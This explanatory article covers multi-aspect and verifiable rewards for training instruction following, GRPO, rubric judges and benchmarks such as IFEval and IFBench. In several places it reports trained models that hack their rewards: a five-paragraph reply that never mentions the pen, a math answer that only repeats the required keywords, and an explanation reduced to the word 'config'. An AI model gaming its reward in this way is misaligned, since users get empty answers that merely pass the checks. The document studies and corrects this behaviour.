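# Multi-aspect rewards for instruction following in language and multimodal models

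## Why a response is scored on several aspects

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. With a language model, the behaviour is a written response. The score is a number called the reward, and it can come from a person's judgment, another model or a short program. AI developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune models that have already learned to write from large collections of text. One of its main uses is to improve instruction following, which means giving people what they asked for in the form they asked for it.

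Most requests have several requirements, so a trainer has to decide what the reward should measure. The trainer can give each response a single overall grade or use a multi-aspect reward, which scores properties such as correctness, format, length and tone separately and then combines the scores. Trainers use multi-aspect rewards for both text-only models and multimodal models, which also take images.

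### A request with four requirements

Suppose someone gives a multimodal model a bar chart and asks it to describe the chart in three bullet points and under 80 words, naming the largest value. The chart shows how many items a city library lent each year: 310,000 in 2019, 140,000 in 2020, 220,000 in 2021, 365,000 in 2022 and 340,000 in 2023. An aspect is one property of a response that gets its own score, and this request suggests four: the length, the format, whether the response names the largest value, and whether everything it states about the chart is true. The request doesn't mention accuracy, but an inaccurate description would be of little use.

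One possible response is vague. It never gives the largest value:

> - The bars show how many items a city library lent each year from 2019 to 2023.
> - Loans fell by more than half in 2020, then recovered over the next two years.
> - Loans were slightly lower in 2023 than in 2022.

Another gives the value but runs to 89 words:

This bar chart shows how many items a city library lent each year from 2019 to 2023. Loans fell from 310,000 in 2019 to 140,000 in 2020, partly recovered to 220,000 in 2021, and peaked at 365,000 in 2022. In 2023 they slipped to 340,000, which was still above the 2019 level.

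Both responses meet three of the four requirements, so a grade that counts requirements gives each of them 0.75. A person giving an overall mark might also rate them equally. But the vague response needs one more figure and the long response needs fewer words, and a training method that receives only the 0.75 cannot recover this difference.

The aspects also differ in how they can be checked. A constraint is a requirement in the instruction that a response meets or fails. "Under 80 words" and "three bullet points" are hard constraints, because a short program can count words and bullets. "In a friendly tone" would be a soft constraint, because checking it takes judgment. Naming the largest value falls in between. A program can search for "365,000" if someone has recorded the right answer, but it would miss "365 thousand". A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a response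 passes, and a language model used this way is called a judge. To check whether the whole description is true, a judge would need to read the chart correctly or have the underlying figures.

### From a reward to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes each token as an action, which the policy picks from a vocabulary of often more than 50,000 tokens. According to the survey, trainers go beyond showing the model good examples because supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce them token by token. The model therefore learns qualities of the whole response only indirectly, as far as the examples display them.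 Length is one such quality, since no single word in the 89-word response is the mistake.

A training step starts with a prompt. The policy produces several responses to it, called rollouts, and each rollout receives a reward. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below a baseline. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage become less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger this effect. The updated policy produces the rollouts for the next step.

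Much depends on the point of comparison. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for this work, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does away with that network, typically about as large as the policy itself, and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

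A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. When the reward covers the response as a whole, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for the chart request, and the reward is the share of requirements met. The rollouts are the vague response, the long one, one that meets every requirement, and a single true sentence with no bullets or figures. Their rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a sample standard deviation of 0.204, which is calculated by dividing the summed squares by G − 1.

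| Rollout | What it fails | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | nothing | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Vague | largest value | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | length | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Single sentence | format, largest value | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.22 |

The vague and long responses get an advantage of exactly zero, so neither directly updates the policy. The policy can learn to add the missing figure or cut the surplus words only from the contrast between the other two rollouts. A rollout's advantage also depends heavily on the other rewards in its group. If the vague response is grouped with three others that each score 0.50, its advantage becomes 1.5, higher than that of the complete response above. Training would then reinforce a description that omits the largest value. If all four rewards are equal, the policy has no difference to learn from.

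GRPO relies on comparing responses within a group, so it often needs many more rollouts per prompt than older methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model trained to reason at length before answering, used 16.

GRPO limits how far updates move the policy in two ways. Within a step, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the rollout, and clips the ratio so that moving it past a set margin doesn't increase the objective further. It also penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it stood at the start of training. It measures this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which it estimates for each token as r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's.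 The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the policy's is twice the reference model's. A coefficient, β, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without the penalty, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with a fresh copy of the policy every 400 steps. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty.

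### From one learned score to separate checks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the template for training on human judgments of instruction following. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response one overall score, and then trained the policy with PPO to raise that score, with a KL penalty on every token. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses so that the gap between their scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, so if contractors split evenly between the vague chart description and the long one, the reward model learns to score them alike.

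InstructGPT learned a lot from a single score. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and the InstructGPT models more often obeyed explicit constraints such as a limit on paragraphs. Contractors recorded whether each response they evaluated satisfied the constraint in the instruction, but the reward was still a single number that reflected one set of priorities. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, while for the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Changing the reward from one ordering to the other would have required ranking the responses again.

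Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label combines every quality of a response, while collecting preferences for each quality takes more data and a separate reward model for each. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied answering questions at length from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error, and the team used these labels to train separate reward models for relevance (which also covered repetition and incoherence), factuality and completeness. The policy's reward was a weighted sum of the three, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. Marking errors took annotators about as long as ranking responses, roughly six minutes per question.

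They also trained the same starting model on overall preferences. This reduced factual errors but made irrelevance, repetition and incoherence more common than before reinforcement learning, a trade-off that a single score can hide. With separate rewards, factuality improved further and relevance held steady. Annotators judging overall quality preferred the model with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The human evaluation covered only 200 questions, so this gap could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring aspects separately, because the relevance and factuality rewards were given piece by piece through the response, while the overall score was given only at the end.

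The stronger evidence for splitting the reward comes from tests in which Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages, so responses became about three quarters longer and the relevance score fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered without consulting the passages and made things up. Each reward was needed to maintain its own aspect, often because the other rewards favored responses that were worse on it. Changing the weights also improved one aspect at the expense of another. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the share of response segments that the reward model judged free of relevance errors from 43% to 64%, but the share of sentences free of factual errors fell from 86% to 76%.

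Single aspects may also be easier to judge. The completeness model picked the more complete of two responses 70.9% of the time, while the overall-preference model matched the annotators' choice only 57.2% of the time. This gap suggests that completeness has a clearer answer than overall quality, though it doesn't show that one model was better built, because the tasks differ. Annotators also agreed more often about particular errors than about overall preferences.

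Some aspects can be scored without a learned model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program or a known answer determines the reward. A response scored 10 if it passed and 0 if it didn't. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions with constraints. Each type of constraint had its own checking program. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that programs can check, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.1 to 82.4. Some runs reached 84.8 but tended to do worse on other tests, so the team didn't choose them.

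*Tülu 3* rewarded correct answers on mathematics prompts and meeting the constraint on constraint prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* scored two aspects of the same response, adding accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. A later stage added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but made coding slightly worse. Adding rewards is simple, but GRPO then normalizes only the total, and *GDPO* (2026) reports that normalizing this way blurs distinctions between different combinations of rewards.

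Programs can't check a friendly tone or a clear explanation, so trainers also write rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a verifier checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The four requirements of the chart request form a rubric with equal weights. A trainer who cares more about the largest value than about a few extra words can give the largest value a weight of 0.4 and the other three requirements 0.2 each. The long response then scores 0.8 and the vague one 0.6, so they no longer tie.

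All of these rewards only approximate what people want, and a policy can learn to raise its reward without better meeting those wants, which is called reward hacking. During the training of *DeepSeek-R1*, the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, and the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Policies can also hack rewards based on programs and rubrics. Lambert and colleagues asked one of their models for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs with dividers between them. It replied with "Paragraph 1" through "Paragraph 5" and never mentioned the pen. The reward for that type of prompt checked only the constraint.

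## How instruction following is measured

How well a model appears to follow instructions depends on which requirements a test covers and which verifier checks them. For example, the five-paragraph reply that never mentions the pen would get full marks on a test that checked only format. Some tests use programs, which can check only hard constraints. Others give a judge a rubric for each prompt, so they can also cover soft constraints and the task itself.

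### Constraints that programs can check

Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in 2023, and it became the most popular test that uses code to check instruction following. Each of its 541 prompts contains up to three constraints, such as a limit on the number of sentences or a ban on commas, and a short Python function checks each constraint. The constraints come from 25 templates. Many templates have blanks for numbers or keywords, so one template can yield many constraints.

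IFEval no longer separates strong models from weak ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) noted that even models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at 96.7%. The highest score on the list was 96.8%.

Pyatkin and colleagues argued that most models had learned IFEval's templates without learning to follow constraints in general. Training on those templates could easily have caused this. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. Pyatkin's team therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. They collected some constraints by asking language model users which ones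 they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question in the response. The team kept only constraints that a Python function could check and attached them to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Annotators then confirmed that each constraint suited its request.

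IFBench, like IFEval, has strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring removes the opening or closing line and some font markers, such as the asterisks that make text bold, before checking. Suppose a model writes a 75-word description of the library chart but puts the line "Here is the description you asked for:" before it. The total is 82 words, so the response fails the 80-word limit under strict scoring and passes under loose scoring. Loose scoring can also pass a response that should fail, such as one with a banned word in that opening line.

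Models did much worse on the new constraints. Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench, where leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, also scored below 50%. Because the task and the scoring were the same, Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to the known constraints.

The gap alone doesn't establish this, because the team also picked IFBench's constraints to be challenging. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither. A training experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence because it changed only the numbers in the constraints, not their types. For example, a model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than a model trained on that lower range. Some of what the models learned was evidently tied to particular values.

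Neither test measures whether the model did the task. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and Chen, 2026) points out that a model can pass an IFEval prompt with incoherent nonsense, provided it avoids commas or a forbidden letter. Sometimes the task and the constraint conflict, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. A usable recipe will probably fail the check, while a list of unrelated words will pass. They found that many models prioritized the recipe, whereas models trained on constraint rewards tended to prioritize the constraint. A higher score can therefore reflect a change in priorities as well as an improvement in skill.

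### Counting constraints and counting prompts

The same set of verdicts can produce two very different scores:

per-constraint accuracy = constraints met / all constraints in the test

per-prompt accuracy = prompts with every constraint met / all prompts in the test

The vague description and the long description of the library chart each met three of four constraints. Together they score 75% per constraint, but 0% per prompt because neither met all four.

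If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all n constraints in a prompt with probability pⁿ. For example, a model that meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time would meet all ten about 60% of the time.

| Constraints in the prompt | All met, at 90% each | All met, at 95% each | All met, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
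| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 13% | 67% |

Real failures needn't be independent. Suppose a model misses 50 of the 1,000 constraints in a set of 100 prompts with ten constraints each. Its per-constraint accuracy is 95% however the misses are distributed, but its per-prompt accuracy is 50% if each miss falls in a different prompt and 95% if the misses fill five prompts completely. Someone who needs every requirement met would care about this difference, while someone who can fix a small slip by hand might prefer the model with scattered misses.

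IFBench scores are usually per prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab counts a prompt as passed only if the response satisfies all its constraints. Liquid AI's *IFBench* configuration runs each of the 300 prompts five times and reports the average per-prompt accuracy under loose scoring. The choice between per-prompt and per-constraint scoring matters less here than on tests with long rubrics, because an IFBench prompt has at most two constraints.

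### Rubrics and judges

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test from Meta with 1,645 dialogs. Human experts working through the data vendor Surge AI wrote the prompts and rubrics. Some dialogs are single requests with at least six instructions. Others are longer conversations in which earlier instructions still apply. For example, if a user has ruled out songs unsuitable for families, a karaoke playlist several turns later should leave them out. The remaining dialogs test whether the model follows a system prompt, the text in which a developer sets rules for the model before the conversation starts.

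Each rubric has up to 20 criteria and applies only to the model's last response. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini judges each criterion separately. A response passes only if it meets all of them, so the scores are per-prompt accuracies. GPT-5 had the highest average in the paper, at 77.9%.

| Category | Dialogs | Average criteria | Average turns | GPT-5's score | Implied rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
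| Complex single requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| System prompts | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes failures are independent and every dialog has the average number of criteria. Per criterion, GPT-5 seems to have had more trouble with instructions from earlier turns than with system prompts. System prompts look slightly harder on the raw scores, but their rubrics are also much longer.

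He and colleagues also found that most models did worse when they reasoned less before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.4% to 60.9%, though Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary requests, because the annotators kept only prompts that a model had failed. The team also avoided prompts that test other abilities, such as factual accuracy, so AdvancedIF wouldn't measure the fourth requirement of the chart request, that everything the response states is true.

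*ComplexConstraints* has longer rubrics, with 10 to 40 criteria for each of about 1,000 single-turn prompts. Surge AI, where Mehta and colleagues work, built the dataset for both testing and training, and also released a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria. In one prompt, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that covers the languages each role requires, days off, minimum staffing for each shift and a dishwasher every night, and that doesn't assign pork preparation to employees whose religion forbids it. Many of these constraints matter only in combination. For instance, hiring a trainee means more staff in the dining area. A program could check parts of such a schedule, but someone would have to write a new one for every prompt.

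Results on *ComplexConstraints* show how much accuracy per criterion can differ from accuracy per task. Qwen3-235B met 73.9% of the criteria on held-out prompts, but in a separate evaluation it met every criterion on only 4.14% of tasks. If it had a 73.9% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would complete 0.3% of tasks with 19 criteria, the median number in the training data. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that failures cluster in the harder tasks.

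### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

Mehta and colleagues set out five principles for writing rubrics. One of them, Maximum Viable Atomicity, is that a criterion should test the smallest unit that is meaningful to the user. For example, the notes of a C7 chord are C, E, G and B-flat. If each note had its own criterion, an answer with B in place of B-flat would score 75% even though it names a different chord. The whole chord should therefore be one criterion.

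Criteria should also reflect what the user wants, which the literal wording may not fully convey. Someone might ask for classes to improve their Spanish and mention that they already read economics articles in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request could reward beginner's vocabulary lists. To avoid this, rubric writers read several models' responses and describe the user's intent in their own words before they write any criteria.

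Criteria should count in different ways. Most cover things the user would expect, and a response should meet them. Bonus criteria cover useful extras, such as inflation-adjusted figures beside historical prices, and a response loses no credit for leaving them out. Penalty-only criteria cover misconceptions that the user may not know about, and a response loses credit for repeating one but gains none for avoiding it.

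The writers then test each criterion on a judge. They compare the judge's verdict on a reference response with their own and reword the criterion if the verdicts differ. They also edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes with it. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writers reworded the criterion to specify repeated initial stressed consonant sounds.

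The remaining principle is that rubrics for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, should follow the way professionals work. They should include criteria for completeness, factual accuracy, compliance with business rules and correct format.

These principles are plausible, and the chord and alliteration examples show faults in rubrics. But Mehta and colleagues didn't test the principles one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Surge AI also supplies expert-written data to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work well.

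### How often judges are wrong

Judges are usually evaluated by comparing their verdicts with those of humans. Mehta and colleagues cite a comparison from the AdvancedIF project in which an ordinary language model reached an F1 score of 0.515, and a verifier fine-tuned on human verdicts reached 0.728. F1 is calculated for a chosen verdict, such as "met". It combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that humans agree with and the share of humans' "met" verdicts that the judge reproduces. Perfect agreement scores 1. Mehta and colleagues don't name the ordinary model, so 0.515 can't be taken as o3-mini's accuracy on the benchmark.

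Other work also finds that judges make many mistakes and that specific training helps. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can rank several responses to one instruction by how well each follows it, and reports significant deficiencies in current judges. *IF-CRITIC* (2026) describes a model that evaluates responses using a checklist of the instruction's constraints. After training on filtered critiques, the model evaluated instruction following better than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. Rubrics can also cause errors. Mehta and colleagues cite a study that found an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applied both.

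Requiring a response to pass every criterion magnifies some of these errors. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria at random, a response that meets all 20 of its criteria has only a 36% chance of passing. The opposite error raises scores, since a response that fails one criterion still passes whenever the judge overlooks that failure.

If o3-mini wrongly rejected 5% of met criteria at random, a flawless model would score only about 68% on AdvancedIF's complex single requests, which average 7.4 criteria. GPT-5 scored 86.9% on them, so wrongful rejections must be rarer than 5% or concentrated in a few responses. The score doesn't put a similar limit on how many faults o3-mini overlooks.

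### Scores in late 2026

Like IFEval before it, IFBench has become saturated, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, removed it from its main index in June for that reason. In late November, the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 0.4-point gap is about one prompt in 300, well within the uncertainty of about four points either way from the choice of prompts alone. The top three also include none of the strongest late-2026 models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the order may depend more on which models the company has tested than on which follow instructions best.

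Leading models scored below 50% in 2025, far lower than these scores, but we can't tell from the increase whether models now generalize better. IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on them, as they did with IFEval's. A fair test of generalization would again need constraints that no developer has seen.

AdvancedIF has few recent scores. LLM Stats listed only two models when it last updated its table in June 2026. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 led with 85.0%, about seven points above GPT-5's 2025 average. Surge AI, which helped build the test, thinks leading models have largely mastered the test's simple and independent constraints.

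Scores on *ComplexConstraints* have risen too, though by an uncertain amount. In one evaluation by Mehta and colleagues, the best model, GPT-5.1, met every criterion on 16.55% of tasks, but elsewhere their paper gives the best result as 40.4%. In late November 2026, Surge AI's results page for *DAYJOB* and its other benchmarks listed *ComplexConstraints* scores of 73.7% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 70.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The page doesn't specify whether these are percentages of criteria or of whole tasks. If they count tasks, the best result has risen by more than 30 points, but if they count criteria, the share of fully correct responses could still be low.

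The same page lists lower top scores on HANDBOOK.md, which tests how well agents follow a company handbook of about 100 pages while using software tools. Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied for first at 52.3%.

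## Rewards from programs that check constraints

The programs that score IFEval and IFBench can also supply the reward in training. Tülu 3 used IFEval's constraints this way and gained little more than a point on that test. In the paper that introduced IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues extended this approach with IF-RLVR, or RLVR for instruction following. IF-RLVR raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, but made the model much worse at answering ordinary requests.

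### The IF-RLVR recipe

The team drew requests at random from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and appended one to six constraints to each, such as a minimum word count or a keyword that must appear five times. Some constraints contradict each other, so the team kept a list of conflicting combinations and avoided them. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

Of the constraint templates, 25 come from IFEval, and the team wrote 29 more to teach basic skills such as copying and counting. The new templates overlap slightly with IFBench's, although the paper describes them as separate. Both lists include a template that requires a given keyword at a particular position in a particular sentence, and both require palindromes (one in training, at least ten in the test). A single shared template could raise an IFBench score by only a point or two. Still, IFBench's constraints are less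 novel for these models than for models from other developers.

During training, a short Python function checks each constraint. The reward for a rollout on a prompt with n constraints is

reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

where vᵢ is the result of the check on constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ let the trainer make some constraints count for more. Suppose each constraint is worth one point. A rollout that meets three of four constraints then earns 3. Dividing by the number of constraints would give 0.75 instead, but GRPO would treat the two rewards identically. Every rollout in a group answers the same prompt, so the division shrinks the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, and the advantages stay the same. The scale matters only when the trainer adds a reward of another kind.

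The policy wrote 16 rollouts per prompt, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

### What to put in the prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with one, even though neither test they used, IFBench or IFEval, has more than three constraints per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, which has learned from text but has not been trained as an assistant. Its IFBench score was 48.9 after training with one constraint per prompt, 59.5 with up to three, and 54.1 with up to six. Its IFEval score was highest with up to six, at 85.8, compared with 71.2 with one.

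The best number of constraints per prompt above one is uncertain, because other details of a run matter as much. The five-constraint run in this comparison scored 79.9 on IFEval, while another run from the same base model scored 87.8. Prompts with more constraints also give the policy more checks to learn from, so the number of checks may explain part of the benefit.

Training on more varied constraints also helped. Policies did worse on numbers outside their training range, but training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better, so a trainer doesn't need to guess exactly which limits users will set. Adding more of IFEval's templates to the 29 new ones improved IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench.

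Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while leaving out format constraints barely changed them. The starting model already met 94% of IFEval's format constraints but only 69% of its length constraints, so it had less to learn about format.

People also add requirements after seeing a first answer. To cover this, Pyatkin and colleagues made multi-turn prompts, in which the user has already received a response to a request and asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the assistant version of the base model, on each kind of prompt separately and on a mix.

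| Training prompts | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFEval, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixed | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

The mix gave the best IFBench scores in both settings but lowered the single-turn IFEval score by 2.5 points. Training only on rewrites gave a single-turn IFBench score 11 points lower than single-turn training did, and it didn't help even with IFBench's own rewrites.

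The choice of starting model also affected generalization. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that the team trained to reason before answering, reached 54.1 on IFBench, while a Tülu 3 model built on the same Llama model but already trained as an assistant reached 44.6. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, but the base models also had a limit of 10,240 tokens and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Training a base model this way also didn't produce a usable assistant, at least from Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 15.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 83.2 for the Tülu 3 model.

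### GRPO or preference pairs

Trainers can also use the checking programs to build preference data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts during training. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five existing models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that failed at least one constraint. They then used DPO and GRPO to train the same starting models on the same 31,751 prompts.

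| Starting model (Tülu 3 8B) | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then general DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then general DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, but its lead was largest on IFEval, whose templates were in the training prompts. Its leads on IFBench, 3.4 and 1.3 points, amount to about ten and four prompts out of 300. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because GRPO learned from the policy's own responses and DPO from those of other models.

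However, training GRPO on the same prompts as DPO took away one of its strengths. A preference pair needs a response that meets every constraint, and the five models produced one for only 6% to 26% of prompts. More than half of those prompts had a single constraint, and 2% had five. GRPO can learn from a harder prompt as long as some rollouts meet more constraints than others, but here it was limited to prompts that suited DPO. This may be one reason it reached only 30.6 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 in the team's main run from the same model.

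Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had the same shortage in *IFDecorator*. They sampled 64 responses to each training prompt, but only 20% of the prompts yielded a usable pair for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.6 on IFEval before training, and slightly lower after either DPO or fine-tuning on the responses that passed. Their reinforcement learning method, which also used a judge, raised the score to 83.7.

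### What the policy lost

The main IF-RLVR run started from Tülu-3-8B-DPO, the version of Tülu 3 before its own RLVR stage. Pyatkin and colleagues report that the model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The largest gain in accuracy, from 7.0% to 48.1%, was on IFBench's constraints about individual words, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers.

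Over the same run, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In that test, a judge compares a model's responses to general requests with those of a reference model. The test doesn't add constraints to the requests, so the policy had become worse at open-ended answers even without them. Its scores fell less on GSM8K, from 84.3 to 83.2, and on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, from 68.7 to 66.4.

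In an extreme example from the paper, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells two more a day for every 1 yuan it cuts the price. The model has to find the cut that gives the highest daily profit. (The answer is 15 yuan, for a profit of 1,250 yuan.) Its response must also have at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, at least five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The response repeated those five words in bold many times and contained no calculation.

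The model could have kept working on the problem and still met the constraints by including the odd keywords in a long worked solution, but this would have earned no more reward than repeating the keywords. Repetition is probably also safer, since a response made only of keywords is unlikely to leave one out.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same loss of quality in all five setups they tested. They trained on the 95,373 prompts released with IFBench, starting from Tülu-3-8B-DPO and from two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10, based on how well each response answered the request with its constraints removed. Averaged across the setups, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

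This measure is somewhat unfair to obedient responses, because a judge who doesn't know that the user asked for one word per line, for instance, may mark a response down for it. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. On those prompts, the starting model had already met the constraint with a better answer. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The starting model explained the function and passed. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole response was "config", which also passed.

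The gains didn't carry over well to broader tests either. Yoon and colleagues tested models before and after IF-RLVR on three benchmarks with criteria that programs can't fully check, including part of AdvancedIF. Only 14 of 45 scores improved.

### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed to repair the reward with a second opinion from Tülu 3's reward model. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

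F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one point per constraint, a prompt with four constraints gives these rewards:

| Constraints met | S above 7 | S at or below 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

Clearing the reward model's threshold is worth 1.5 points, more than meeting one constraint but less than meeting two. A response that meets one constraint and clears the threshold (2 points) therefore beats one that meets two without clearing it (1.5), but loses to one that meets three without clearing it (2.5). In the flower-shop case, the repeated keywords would earn 3.5 if the reward model scored them below the threshold, and a good solution that missed only the word count would earn 4. An excellent answer that met no constraints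 would earn nothing.

This balance depends on the scale of V. If V were the share of constraints met, the reward model would outweigh all the checks together. A response that met one of five constraints and scored well on the reward model would earn 1.2, while one that met all five but scored poorly on the reward model would earn 0.5.

| Test | Before training | Checks only | Checks and reward model |
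|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |

The repaired run largely restored general quality, recovering 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2. It kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained on IFEval but only 4.5 of the 19.1 gained on IFBench, which has less familiar constraints.

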